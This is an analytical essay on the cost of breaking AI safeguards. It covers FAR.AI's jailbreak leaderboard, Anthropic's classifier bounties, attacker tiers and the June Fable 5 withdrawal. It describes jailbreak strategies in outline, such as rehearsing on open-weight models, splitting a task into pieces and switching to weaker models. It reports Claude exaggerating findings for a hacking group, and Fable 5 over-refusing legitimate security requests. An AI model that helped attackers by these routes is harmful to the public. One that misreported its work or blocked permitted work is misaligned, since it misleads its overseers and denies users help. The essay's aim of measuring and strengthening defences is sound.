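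Attackers can also avoid detection by rehearsing somewhere the developer can't see. Similarly, someone who guesses passwords through a bank's login page risks a lockout, but someone with a stolen file of scrambled passwords can test guesses privately. Florencio, Herley and van Oorschot, in *An Administrator's Guide to Internet Password Research*, found that such offline attacks are possible in far fewer situations than people generally believe. Rehearsing a jailbreak may be easier, since anyone can download an open-weight model to practise on.

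Whether rehearsal helps depends on how often the rehearsed attacks also work on the real target. Few attacks transferred between generations of Google's Gemma models. If 5% of rehearsed attacks work on the target, and each failure still has a 5% chance of losing the account, the attacker needs about two accounts instead of 51. If 20% work, one account is usually enough.

Detection doesn't work for open-weight models, and attackers who can get the help they want from one don't need to attack a well-guarded model.

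### Whether the weakest safeguard decides

Hal Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, describes three ways a system's reliability can depend on several people's work. It depends on the sum of everyone's effort in the total-effort case, on whoever does least in the weakest-link case, and on whoever does most in the best-shot case. Anderson and Moore, in *The Economics of Information Security*, apply this to software. Programming can be a weakest-link task, because one careless programmer can introduce a vulnerability, while testing is closer to total effort. They conclude that software companies should hire more testers and fewer but more competent programmers.

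A model behind several safeguards can fit any of the three cases. If an attack has to pass every layer and the layers fail independently, halving any layer's miss rate halves the share of attacks that get through, so the result resembles total effort. If every attack that beats the strongest layer also beats the others, the strongest layer alone determines the result, as in the best-shot case, and improving a weaker layer achieves nothing. Yang's language-model judges were closer to best shot, while the rules paired with a judge were closer to total effort.

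The maxim that a system is only as strong as its weakest link holds when attackers can choose between paths. If a developer filters its chat product carefully but leaves another way to reach the same model unfiltered, attackers will use the unfiltered one. It does not hold for a path on which every attack must pass several good, independent layers.

Varian's model also predicts free riding. When security depends on total effort, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs does the work and the others rely on it. A company that builds an agent on another firm's model might leave filtering to the model's developer, while the developer expects the company to restrict the agent, and neither layer would get built.

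### Attackers who need a profit and attackers who need one success

Most internet users neglect some security precautions, yet most come to no apparent harm in a given year. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) explains this by looking at what attacks earn. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally get an attacker into their bank account, but learning a million dogs' names costs far more than the information is worth. An attacker who targets people in bulk has to profit on average, so they face everyone's combined defences instead of the weakest person's.

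Herley (2014) explains in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* that an attacker's average gain, counting failed attacks as well as successful ones, must cover the costs of finding victims, breaking in and turning access into money. Finding victims is hard when few people are worth attacking. If one person in 10,000 would be profitable and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to pay off, the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times as common among profitable victims as among everyone else.

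Attackers also struggle to get the money out, because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. Herley reports that a network of hijacked computers sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 but apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million. Many weaknesses that attackers could technically exploit stay unused because exploiting them would not pay.

AI may make some of those weaknesses profitable to attack. Vauda's *Failure got cheap* summarises a May 2025 paper by Carlini and colleagues that values an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the cost of finding the flaw and developing the attack. If that cost is $50,000 and each victim yields $10, an attacker needs more than 5,000 victims to profit. If AI cuts the cost to $500, a program with 51 vulnerable users becomes worth attacking.

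Herley's argument is much less reassuring about an attacker who wants a single catastrophic success, because it covers only attackers who want money. A person seeking help with a biological weapon does not need to repeat the attack at a profit or turn the answer into cash. Herley also notes that a defender could not neglect any defence if the asset were infinitely valuable or attacks cost nothing.

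Such a person can also easily find a target. Herley argues in *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* that attacks requiring effort for each victim are profitable only when value is visible and concentrated in a few victims. The most capable AI models meet both conditions because they are widely known and only a few developers run them.

Layers and detection can put an attack beyond the attacker's means, but the defender has to judge those means correctly. Gaynor warns that a defence planned for amateurs will fare badly against Russian military intelligence. Developers also tend to overestimate how hard their protections are to bypass, so Gaynor recommends measuring the difficulty by red-teaming.

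## Measuring what it costs to break a model's safeguards

In July 2026 FAR.AI made the kind of measurement Gaynor recommends, in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) attacked the leading models of four companies and estimated how much an attacker with their tools would expect to spend to find one universal jailbreak for each. Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost a few hundred dollars or less to jailbreak in most domains. The team could not break Claude Fable 5 or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

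### How the test works

The team assembled 67 known techniques, most of them adapted from published papers, code repositories and online forums. These can combine into more than 100 million attacks, too many to run, so the team drew 1,000 combinations at random and one experienced red-teamer chose another 500 by judgement.

Each attack carried harmful requests from five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. Each domain had 72 requests. Half asked for specific technical details without stating a purpose, and the other half were less technical but plainly harmful.

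Running 1,500 attacks on all 360 requests against four models would take more than two million tries, so the team filtered the attacks in three stages. In the first stage, an attack had to work on at least 4 of 8 requests in a domain. In the second, it had to work on at least half of another 24. The team then tested the remaining attacks on all 72 requests in the domain, and counted an attack as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain if it worked on at least 75% of them. The filter should discard few real jailbreaks, since an attack that works 75% of the time has a 97% chance of passing the first stage.

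Without a jailbreak, all four models refused nearly every request. The team sent each request to each model ten times and counted it as answered if any of the ten replies gave harmful help. Fable 5 answered none of the 360 requests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini answered one each, and Grok answered 15. Testing only direct requests would have shown little difference between the models.

### What the search found

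Random search found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok and 18 for Gemini. The red-teamer's 500 combinations produced 385 for Grok and 231 for Gemini. Neither method found any for Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

These counts understate the value of experience because the expert's pool was only half as large. On Grok, 6.3% of the random combinations worked, compared with 77% of the expert's attacks. On Gemini, the rates were 1.8% and 46%. A random searcher would need to try about 16 candidates to find one that works on Grok and 56 to find one that works on Gemini, while the expert would need one or two for either model. The expert's attacks were also more likely to work in three or more domains, even though the expert had not tailored them to any model.

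The expert's attacks did best on nearly the same models and domains as random attacks did. Experience mostly helped the expert leave out combinations that add nothing, and did not seem to help with finding new kinds of weakness.

Timm and colleagues also tested the previous version of Grok, Grok 4.3. Expert-guided attacks found ten universal jailbreaks for biology in Grok 4.3 and none in Grok 4.5. In the other four domains, they found about as many in the newer model as in the old one, or more. The developer had apparently strengthened only the biology safeguards.

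### How grading errors affect the counts

Three automated graders, all running on a small OpenAI model, judged whether each attack had worked. They assessed whether the answer complied, whether it addressed the request, and how many of the expected harmful details it contained. To test the graders, five members of FAR.AI's red team labelled 600 attempts by hand and rechecked every case where their label differed from the graders' result. The graders counted 2.3% of the failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

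Because nearly a quarter of successes are missed, an attack would have to work on about 98% of requests to reach the 75% threshold if the errors fell evenly across requests. The published jailbreak counts are therefore probably too low. Timm and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, and argue that the errors do not change the ranking.

The problem is worst in biology, where the graders missed a third of the successes. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score about 67% on average and would usually not pass. Grading errors may therefore partly explain why no biology jailbreaks were recorded for Grok 4.5 and Gemini. However, ten biology attacks on Grok 4.3 still passed, and both companies appear to guard biology more closely than other subjects. Their systems blocked at least 80% of direct biology requests before the model wrote anything, compared with 39%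 or less in every other domain.

### Two ways to put a price on a jailbreak

The simpler of FAR.AI's two dollar figures is the money it spent on random search divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. This comes to $58 for Grok and $278 for Gemini, which implies total spending of about $3,700 on Grok and $5,000 on Gemini. FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes $58 as the price of an attack that worked in every domain tested. But the technical report counts attacks that are universal in at least one domain, and random search found none for biology.

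An average of this kind has two weaknesses. It treats ten minor variations on one idea as ten discoveries, and it doesn't describe what an attacker who needs only one jailbreak would do. Timm and colleagues therefore also model an attacker who takes candidates in random order, tries each on 8 requests, and runs a longer test on any that work on at least half. The attacker stops at the first candidate that passes the longer test. The expected cost is

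cost = c × [8 + s × (103 − 8)] × (V / W) × D

Here c is the average price of one attempt, which depends on the length of the text and what the company charges for its model. The part in square brackets is the average number of attempts per candidate. Every candidate gets 8 attempts, and the share s that passes this short test goes on to a total of 103. A total of 103 is enough to distinguish an attack that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of accepting the weaker attack and a 20% risk of rejecting the stronger one.

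The attacker expects to go through V/W candidates, where V is the size of the pool and W is the sum of the candidates' chances of passing both tests. D corrects for near-duplicates.

Suppose an attempt costs 5 cents, 10% of candidates pass the short test, and W is 20 in a pool of 1,000. The attacker averages 17.5 attempts per candidate over 50 candidates, which costs about $44. If D is 2, the estimate doubles to about $88.

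To calculate D, the team measures how many techniques each pair of attacks shares, leaving out any that all the attacks use. If ten equally good jailbreaks had nothing in common, D would be 1. If all ten used the same combination of techniques, D would be 10, and the estimated cost would be ten times as high.

This correction is questionable as a description of the attacker's cost, because someone drawing at random from the pool would find one of ten near-identical jailbreaks just as soon as one of ten different ones. The correction makes more sense as an adjustment for how many separate weaknesses a model has, since ten jailbreaks built on one idea may form a single patch region, which the developer could close with one repair.

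The modelled costs for each domain are below.

| Domain | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | $102 | $307 | more than $14,200 |
| Biological | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 | more than $14,200 |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | $393 | more than $14,200 |
| Explosives | $164 | $316 | more than $14,200 |
| Cyber | $206 | $581 | more than $14,200 |

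The two methods can give very different figures for the cost of breaking the same model. FAR.AI's announcement puts the price of breaking Grok in the cyber domain at $24, the average spend per jailbreak, while the modelled cost is $206. The modelled cost covers a longer test and includes the duplicate correction.

The dollar amounts also depend heavily on how the attacker tests candidates. Across the screening rules that Timm and colleagues tried, the median cost over the five domains ranged from $120 to $925 for Grok and from $285 to $3,300 for Gemini. The models ranked in the same order under every rule, so the ranking is much more reliable than the dollar amounts.

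### Why $14,200 is a floor

The search found no working attacks on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, so the formula would put W close to zero and give an unlimited cost. Timm and colleagues instead asked how common working attacks could be if a search had missed them all. If three in every thousand combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would contain no working ones only about 5% of the time. They take three in a thousand as the highest plausible rate and calculate the cost from it.

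At that rate, an attacker would go through about 333 candidates on average. The true rate could be much lower, or even zero, in which case an attacker using these tools would never find a jailbreak, whatever they spent. So $14,200 may not be enough to buy a jailbreak for Fable 5. It is a lower bound on the average cost, and some attackers would spend less. At exactly three in a thousand, about one attacker in four would succeed within the first 100 candidates.

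The floor is the same $14,200 wherever the search found nothing, including for Grok and Gemini in biology, even though the companies charge different prices. It is also the same for an attacker who skips the short test, although the published formula could make it up to 13 times as high in that case. The figure is better read as the limit of what this search could detect than as a property of any one model.

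*FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* compares the $14,200 with $58, but one is a modelled minimum and the other an average spend. Using modelled costs for both, the gap between the models is still very large, at least 139-fold for Grok in chemistry and at least 24-fold for Gemini in the cyber domain.

### What the price leaves out

The estimate covers only what the attacker pays to query the model. It assumes the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which took expertise to build, and excludes the value of the attacker's time. FAR.AI warns in its announcement that the figures are "not a price anyone would pay on a market".

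It also leaves out the attacker's cost of being detected. Trying 333 candidates 8 times each means nearly 2,700 failures. If each failure carried a 5% chance of losing an account, as in the earlier example, the attacker would need more than 130 accounts. If the developer watches for repeated failures, the attacker's true cost could be well above the floor.

Other omissions make the measured price too high. The leaderboard excludes adaptive attacks, in which an attacker or a program uses each response to revise the next attempt, because running them on this scale would have cost too much. Timm and colleagues note that such attacks can be especially effective against the best-defended models, where fixed attacks stop making progress. The results are therefore least informative about the two models that did best. Amazon's researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards in June, though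 Anthropic considered it minor.

The graders also did not check whether the harmful answers were accurate. Earlier research found that jailbreaking a model could make its answers worse, but Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which this effect disappears as models become more capable, so developers cannot rely on it.

Any such measurement also goes out of date. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that models' scores on a test of biological safeguards changed from one day to the next. SecureBio takes this as evidence that developers keep adjusting their systems. An estimate may therefore stop applying within months, even if the model's name hasn't changed.

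### Counting attempts

*Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* notes that there is no agreed way to compare safeguards across models. Testers have used several other measures, some of which cover newer models than FAR.AI's July test.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports the chance that a single attempt breaks a model. In November 2026, the success rate for attempts involving biological weapons was 2.9% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 3.3% for GPT-6.2 Sol and 6.2% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. For chemical weapons, the rates were 1.4%, 2.3% and 5.7%, respectively.

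These figures are consistent with the finding that OpenAI's earlier model had no universal jailbreak, because they measure something much easier. At 2.9% per attempt, an attacker would get one forbidden answer after about 34 attempts on average. FAR.AI's threshold requires the same attack to work on 54 of 72 requests, so a model could often give forbidden answers even if no attack meets that threshold.

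Someone who keeps trying may also do better than the single-attempt rate suggests. According to iAfrica, the tracker found that chemical and biological safeguards weaken under sustained pressure.

An average over many attackers can hide large differences in skill. In a public contest that Gray Swan ran in November 2026, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages to 26 models, and 2.8% of the messages broke a model's safeguards. Attempts succeeded 11.4% of the time against the easiest model to break, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, and 0.3% of the time against the hardest, GPT-6.1 Terra. Only 1,179 participants, about a quarter, broke any model.

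### Timing experts

Measuring cost in hours of expert work takes skill into account. The UK AI Security Institute recorded how long its red-teamers needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in two models released six months apart, between 2024 and 2025. The newer model took about 40 times as much effort, according to the institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*. That matches the rise from ten minutes to seven hours that Davies described, though the team still broke every system it tested.

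The improvement did not extend to every subject or company. Davies reported that one jailbreak for biological misuse took five hours, while jailbreaks for other harmful content took ten minutes. Open-weight models were 15 times easier to break than closed ones. A developer that advertises its safeguards in its strongest subject may therefore mislead people about the rest.

Measuring expert hours accounts for attackers who learn from each failure, which FAR.AI's random search leaves out. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, seven hours would cost $1,400, a tenth of the leaderboard's lower bound for its strongest models. The models and thresholds differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a skilled person who adapts could succeed for much less than an unskilled one searching at random.

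However, the result depends on who does the work. A different team might take twice as long, and a newly published attack could cut hours to minutes without any change in the model. The hours also exclude the time the experts spent acquiring their skills. They describe what a few well-practised people can do and provide little evidence about what a novice could do. The 40-fold figure comes from a single pair of models. The AI Security Institute adds that getting a model to comply does not show that its information is accurate or that a novice could use it.

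### Measuring computation

In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2026) measure effort by the number of arithmetic operations a computer performs during an attack. They object that an ordinary attack success rate treats all attempts as taking the same effort. Two methods might both succeed half the time within 100 queries, even though one needs a thousand times as much computation to prepare each query.

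Researchers plotted an attack's chance of success against the computation used so far, and summarised the curve by the average computation an attack needs to succeed. They applied this to ten models from three families, at four stages of training, using three kinds of attack. Within one model, the computation needed to get harmful answers varied by up to about five times between categories of harm. Safety training raised the computation needed overall, but some categories still needed much less than others.

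Models sometimes became easier to break from one stage of safety training to the next. Larger models resisted the attacks that need the most computation better than smaller ones did, but they had much less of an advantage against attacks that reuse a fixed template, which need little computation. Making models larger may therefore add little protection against the attacks that need the least computation.

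Computation is a good way to compare automated attacks because it doesn't change when a company changes its prices. But it leaves out human effort. A jailbreak that took an expert a week to devise may need almost no computation, so this measure would put its cost near zero. Ehghaghi and colleagues also found that attacks developed on one model can work on another, so practicing on a different model first can lower both the attacker's costs and the risk of detection.

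### When a refused attacker tries another model

All of these measures assume that the attacker must break a particular model. But someone who wants help with a task can use any model that is good enough, so the cost of getting that help is the lowest cost among those models.

In the leaderboard's figures for chemistry, Grok is the cheapest model to break, at $102. If all four models could do the task, making Fable 5 ten times harder to break would leave the attacker's cost at $102. If Grok's developer matched the strongest safeguards, the cost would rise to Gemini's $307. It would pass $14,200 only if Google then did the same and no other model could help. This is Varian's weakest-link case, except that the links belong to competing companies, which can't strengthen each other's safeguards.

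There is some evidence that people switch models when one refuses. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a user with ties to a military research institute who asked Claude to draft a grant application for research that would have made the chikungunya virus spread more easily and evade immunity. When Claude refused, the user tried to reach less restricted models through VPNs, which hide where a connection comes from. Other groups use several companies' models from the start. According to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026), University of Cambridge research found that Boko Haram militants had used ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek, including to design explosive devices.

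Switching between models takes time, and *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes how an attacker may give up or be noticed by a security team before finding a weak one. But one company may see only a few refused requests while the successful ones go to another company. Attackers could also use a public ranking to choose which model to try, without having to search. FAR.AI left details of the working attacks out of its public report and gave the companies a full version before publication.

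Open-weight models can bring the lowest cost of breaking safeguards close to zero. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), Steph Guerra, who leads its research on AI and biotechnology, says her team tested several of these models and found that their capabilities were "quite comparable" to those of frontier models and that their safeguards were cheap and easy to remove.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in the autumn of 2026, shows that a model that refuses harmful requests may still be easy to break. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, found that it complied with 0.3% of direct requests for help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, but with up to 99.4% when they used a simple attack to bypass its safeguards.

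FAR.AI's researchers used a jailbroken copy of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, to help decide what a harmful answer to each leaderboard request should contain. Nobody checked all of its answers for accuracy, so they don't prove that it could replace a stronger model. But an attacker satisfied with those answers would not have needed to break Fable 5.

### When no other model is good enough

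The argument that attackers can switch to another model fails if only one model can do what they want. A weaker model may be able to explain a procedure in general terms but not help when something goes wrong halfway through. For tasks that only the most capable model can handle, the attacker's cost depends on that model's safeguards, however little it costs to jailbreak other models.

Developers can also make a substitute less useful. Moonshot reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro before releasing it, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). This protects against misuse even after someone removes the safeguards, because a model can't provide a skill it lacks. But legitimate security researchers lose the skill too.

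The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale uses the same reasoning, rating a jailbreak mainly by what it adds to existing tools and models. Tom's Hardware explains that this comparison changes as other models improve. A jailbreak that gives attackers a serious advantage in 2026 might score zero in 2028 if a freely available model can do the same work by then.

Strong safeguards on the leading model therefore delay attackers only until a poorly guarded model catches up. But being the most capable model does not guarantee strong safeguards. Davies reports that differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks in the AI Security Institute's tests, and attributes improvements in resistance to investment in security.

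Safeguards that delay an attacker give other defences more time to work. RAND stresses that information is one small step towards a biological attack, and that an attacker would still have to obtain materials, make the agent and release it. Its researchers propose measures at every stage, such as requiring synthetic DNA companies to screen their orders. A supplier that refuses a dangerous order stops the attacker regardless of which model gave the instructions.

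## What developers spend on testing and what real adversaries can bring

The $14,200 floor for Fable 5 is a lot of money for a hobbyist but almost nothing for an intelligence service. Whether a model's safeguards are good enough therefore depends on who attacks it and how hard the developer's testers have already looked for the same weaknesses. Developers publish some figures about their testing, but evidence about attackers comes mostly from those who were caught.

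### What Anthropic has disclosed about its testing

The most detailed public figures are for Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, which check conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic trains them on examples that a language model writes from a "constitution", a plain-language list of what to allow and block.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of a prototype through a bug bounty, an offer to pay outsiders for each qualifying flaw they report. Of the 405 people invited, about 183 actively participated, and they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task, based on usage logs (90% confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417 hours). Participants had to find one method that would get Claude to answer ten forbidden questions. They submitted 113 reports, but none described a method that got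 all ten questions answered in even half the detail an unguarded model would give.

Anthropic paid $95,000, or about $20 for each hour of testing. The same hours would have cost $944,000 at the $200 an hour assumed earlier for an expert. The contest was cheap because Anthropic paid mainly for results, but some participants were newcomers, whose hours were probably worth less than a specialist's.

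The prototype that survived this test was unusable as a product because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues then built a version that was practical enough to deploy but guarded only against chemical weapons. It refused an extra 0.38% of real traffic and added 23.7% to the computation needed to run the model. In automated tests it blocked more than 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the model without classifiers. But the contest's participants, who had spent thousands of hours attacking the prototype, never attacked this version.

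Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, brought the two closer together. In their final design, a probe reads the model's internal activity as it writes an answer. This takes almost no extra computation because the model produces that activity anyway. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the two scores combined determine whether the answer is blocked. The table compares this design with three others. A serious flaw here means an attack that gets more than five of eight forbidden questions answered in at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

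| System | Computing cost relative to the earlier system | Serious flaws per million attempts | Real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One larger classifier | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The 3.5% is a share of the earlier system's cost. If that system added about 24% to the cost of running the model, as the 2025 version did, the new one would add less than 1%.

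The savings are much better established than the gain in security. Testers made about 198,000 attempts on the final system over an estimated 1,736 hours and found one serious flaw. If that system were no more secure than the earlier one, they would have found 3.7 on average, and one or none about 12% of the time. Bounty participants found no universal jailbreaks for the version with two classifiers in sequence, but Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

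Anthropic has not disclosed its total spending on red-teaming. The two papers leave out salaries and the cost of training the classifiers. For Fable 5, Anthropic gave no headcount for the safeguards team it doubled and no full breakdown of the thousands of hours of testing. An outsider cannot work out from this what a year of testing costs, or how that compares with the company's spending on making its models more capable.

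### Five levels of attacker

Nevo, Karpur and colleagues divided attackers into five levels of "operational capacity" in a 2024 RAND report, *Securing AI Model Weights*. Each level describes roughly the most an attacker could put into a single operation.

| Level | People and time | Budget for the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Amateurs | One capable person for several days | Up to $1,000 |
| 2. Opportunistic professionals | One capable person for several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
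| 3. Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals for several months | Up to $1 million |
| 4. Ordinary operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists for a year | Up to $10 million |
| 5. Those agencies' top priorities | 1,000 specialists, years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion |

The levels were designed for attackers trying to steal a model's parameters, who have to break into a company. A jailbreaker only needs an account, so the same budget probably buys more. Even so, $14,200 is more than the budget at either of the two lowest levels, and less than 2% of the budget at the third.

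The comparison in hours is less favorable to developers. Ten people working full time for three months put in about 4,800 hours, as many as everyone in the 2025 contest combined, so a well-funded criminal group could match the largest test described above. A hundred people working for a year would put in close to 200,000 hours.

In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5, Anthropic says only that it expects its classifiers for hacking to withstand "several days of continuous attack by top red team experts". That should stop most amateurs, and perhaps many lone professionals, who have more time than those experts but usually less skill. Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks told SC Media in *‘Mythos-level’ Fable model released to public* that such protections are "speed bumps rather than barricades" and are unlikely to stop attackers with the time and money to keep testing.

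### Whether real attackers resemble hired experts

Anthropic gives its best testers help that no outsider gets. *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how Anthropic gave two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute, unprotected versions of its models, documents on how the safeguards worked, and the classifiers' scores during their attacks. The scores let a tester see whether a failed attempt came close. These teams found several universal jailbreaks, and one led Anthropic to restructure its safeguards because patching that attack alone would have left similar ones open.

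Known misusers have mostly worked differently. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to attack about 30 organisations, and had broken into a few of them. Claude did an estimated 80–90% of the work. The group posed as a security firm doing defensive tests and gave Claude the work in pieces, so it didn't need a universal jailbreak of the kind contests look for. Its members did need their own hacking skills to check Claude's findings, which Claude sometimes exaggerated.

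The misusers described earlier also got around safeguards more than they defeated them, by looking for less restricted models, using several companies' products or opening fraudulent accounts in bulk. A red team that attacks one model from one account will miss much of this behavior.

However, these cases can't show how common skilled jailbreakers are, because they include only attackers whom investigators noticed. Investigators are least likely to notice an attacker who spends three months on a quiet, reliable jailbreak.

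An attacker's knowledge also affects how useful a jailbreak is. Sharma and colleagues designed their classifiers against people without scientific training, who can't tell a right answer from a wrong one and need help with nearly every step. Their best tester got detailed answers to six of the ten questions. If an untrained attacker had a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each of ten steps, and the steps were independent, the chance of getting all ten would be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. A trained chemist might need help with only one step, and would then have a 60% chance of getting it.

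Some jailbreaks also make the model worse at the task. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 with two jailbreaks that break a request into pieces and disguise the answer. Its score on a set of hard science questions fell from 74% to 49% with one and to 32% with the other. An expert could spot and correct some of those errors, while a novice would probably follow them.

### A thousand hours a month

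Even if most attackers are unskilled, there may be a lot of them. If a model has a billion users and one in a million spends an hour a month trying to break it, that comes to 1,000 people and 1,000 hours a month.

Both rates are assumptions, and the total depends heavily on them. It would be 100,000 hours a month if one user in 100,000 tried and each spent ten hours, but 100 hours a month if one in ten million tried for an hour each.

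At 1,000 hours a month, attackers would pass the 1,736 hours of testing on the newer classifiers in less than two months and the 4,720 hours of the 2025 contest in less than five. A developer can buy more hours before launch, but the attackers' hours keep accumulating while the model is in service.

If those attackers were as good as the paid testers, who found one serious flaw in 1,736 hours, they would have a 44% chance of finding at least one in a given month. This estimate is very rough because it rests on a single find. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from one flaw in about 310 hours to one in about 69,000 hours.

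Many short attempts are also less effective than the same number of hours of sustained work. The one serious flaw took 30 hours to find, so a thousand people who each give up after an hour might never find it. But if one persistent person finds a jailbreak and posts it on a forum, everyone else can copy it.

The developer also learns from these hours, because the failed attempts appear in its logs. Paid testers provide the same information before a mistake can hurt anyone.

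### What testers found in Fable 5

The launch of Fable 5 on June 9, 2026 shows that hours of testing are hard to interpret. Fable 5 is the same model as Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release and gave only to selected partners. Fable 5 adds classifiers that send risky requests to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. News coverage, such as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, repeated Anthropic's statement that more than 1,000 hours of testing had produced no universal jailbreak.

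Most of those hours went into attacking a different model. In the public contest, which accounts for about 1,000 hours, participants attacked Opus 4.8 behind safeguards very similar to Fable 5's. Only a smaller, private contest used Fable 5 itself. Anthropic's system card gives these results for hacking tasks:

| Tester | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Public contest, on Opus 4.8 | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one simple task |
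| Private contest, on Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | None |
| UK AI Security Institute, on Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then some steps of longer attacks |
| Trajectory Labs, mostly on Opus 4.8 | Five days adapting an earlier attack | A working attack on a Firefox flaw, and several simpler tasks |
| 10a Labs, mostly on Opus 4.8 | About 20 hours | None |
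| Anthropic's automated attacker, on Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per task | 5% of tasks |

The British team, from the AI Security Institute, got further in a few hours than the public did in about a thousand. The contest's rules, which Anthropic lists as a limitation, may be one reason. Participants had no programmatic access to the model, so they couldn't automate their attacks, and they couldn't go back a step after a block. Real attackers can often do both. The Institute warned that its result was interim and that the time it took doesn't measure how robust Fable 5 is compared with other models.

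Still, nobody found a universal jailbreak, and the improvement over earlier models was large. The automated attacker completed 57% of the same tasks against Opus 4.8 and 73% against Opus 4.7, both with their normal safeguards. FAR.AI, which published its leaderboard in July, also found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5.

This protection also got in the way of legitimate users. Anthropic said the classifiers were triggered in under 5% of sessions on average. That is far above the 0.05% of requests that the weapons classifiers refused in the January paper, though the figures aren't directly comparable because a session contains many requests and Fable 5 passes a flagged request to another model instead of dropping it. Security researchers still noticed the difference at once. Valentina Palmiotti of IBM complained that Fable 5 rejected anything remotely related to hacking, even a request to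 read a blog post, and Matt Suiche found that asking it to write secure code was enough to trigger the safeguards. Anthropic later updated the biology safeguards to reduce such errors.

### Four days in June

Pliny the Liberator claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 and offered screenshots of answers about hacking, chemistry and explosives as evidence. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, the company argued that some of the answers hadn't come from Fable 5 and that the others contained only general information that was already public. Anthropic also said that Pliny had talked the model out of some refusals, but that the classifiers, which work separately from the model, were still running. If Anthropic's account is right, Pliny got past only one of several layers of defense and obtained nothing of value.

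The claim that mattered came from Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic that also sells access to Anthropic's models. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called administration officials on the night of Thursday, June 11 with a report on how its researchers had got past the safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that night or the next morning.

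Officials spent hours on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at the company told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no details. The formal letter arrived at 5:21 p.m. and barred access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic complied by cutting off access for everyone. A script that the programmer Simon Willison was using to send Fable 5 a greeting every minute first failed at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time (Willison, 2026).

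Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the Amazon report after Anthropic sent it to her. By her account, which Willison quotes, the researchers gave the models code with known or planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to fix it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn the results into scripts that test whether the repairs work.

### Why the parties disagreed about the finding

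Anthropic judged the finding minor based on tests of other models on the same code. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the one exploit that had been demonstrated. Anthropic warned that no developer could release new models if governments recalled them for narrow jailbreaks like this one.

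Moussouris went further and said it wasn't a jailbreak. In her view, defenders need a model that can find, fix and test flaws, and no developer could remove that ability without making the model worse at repairing code. Anthropic chose her to read the report, though she told *The Atlantic* that it wasn't paying her.

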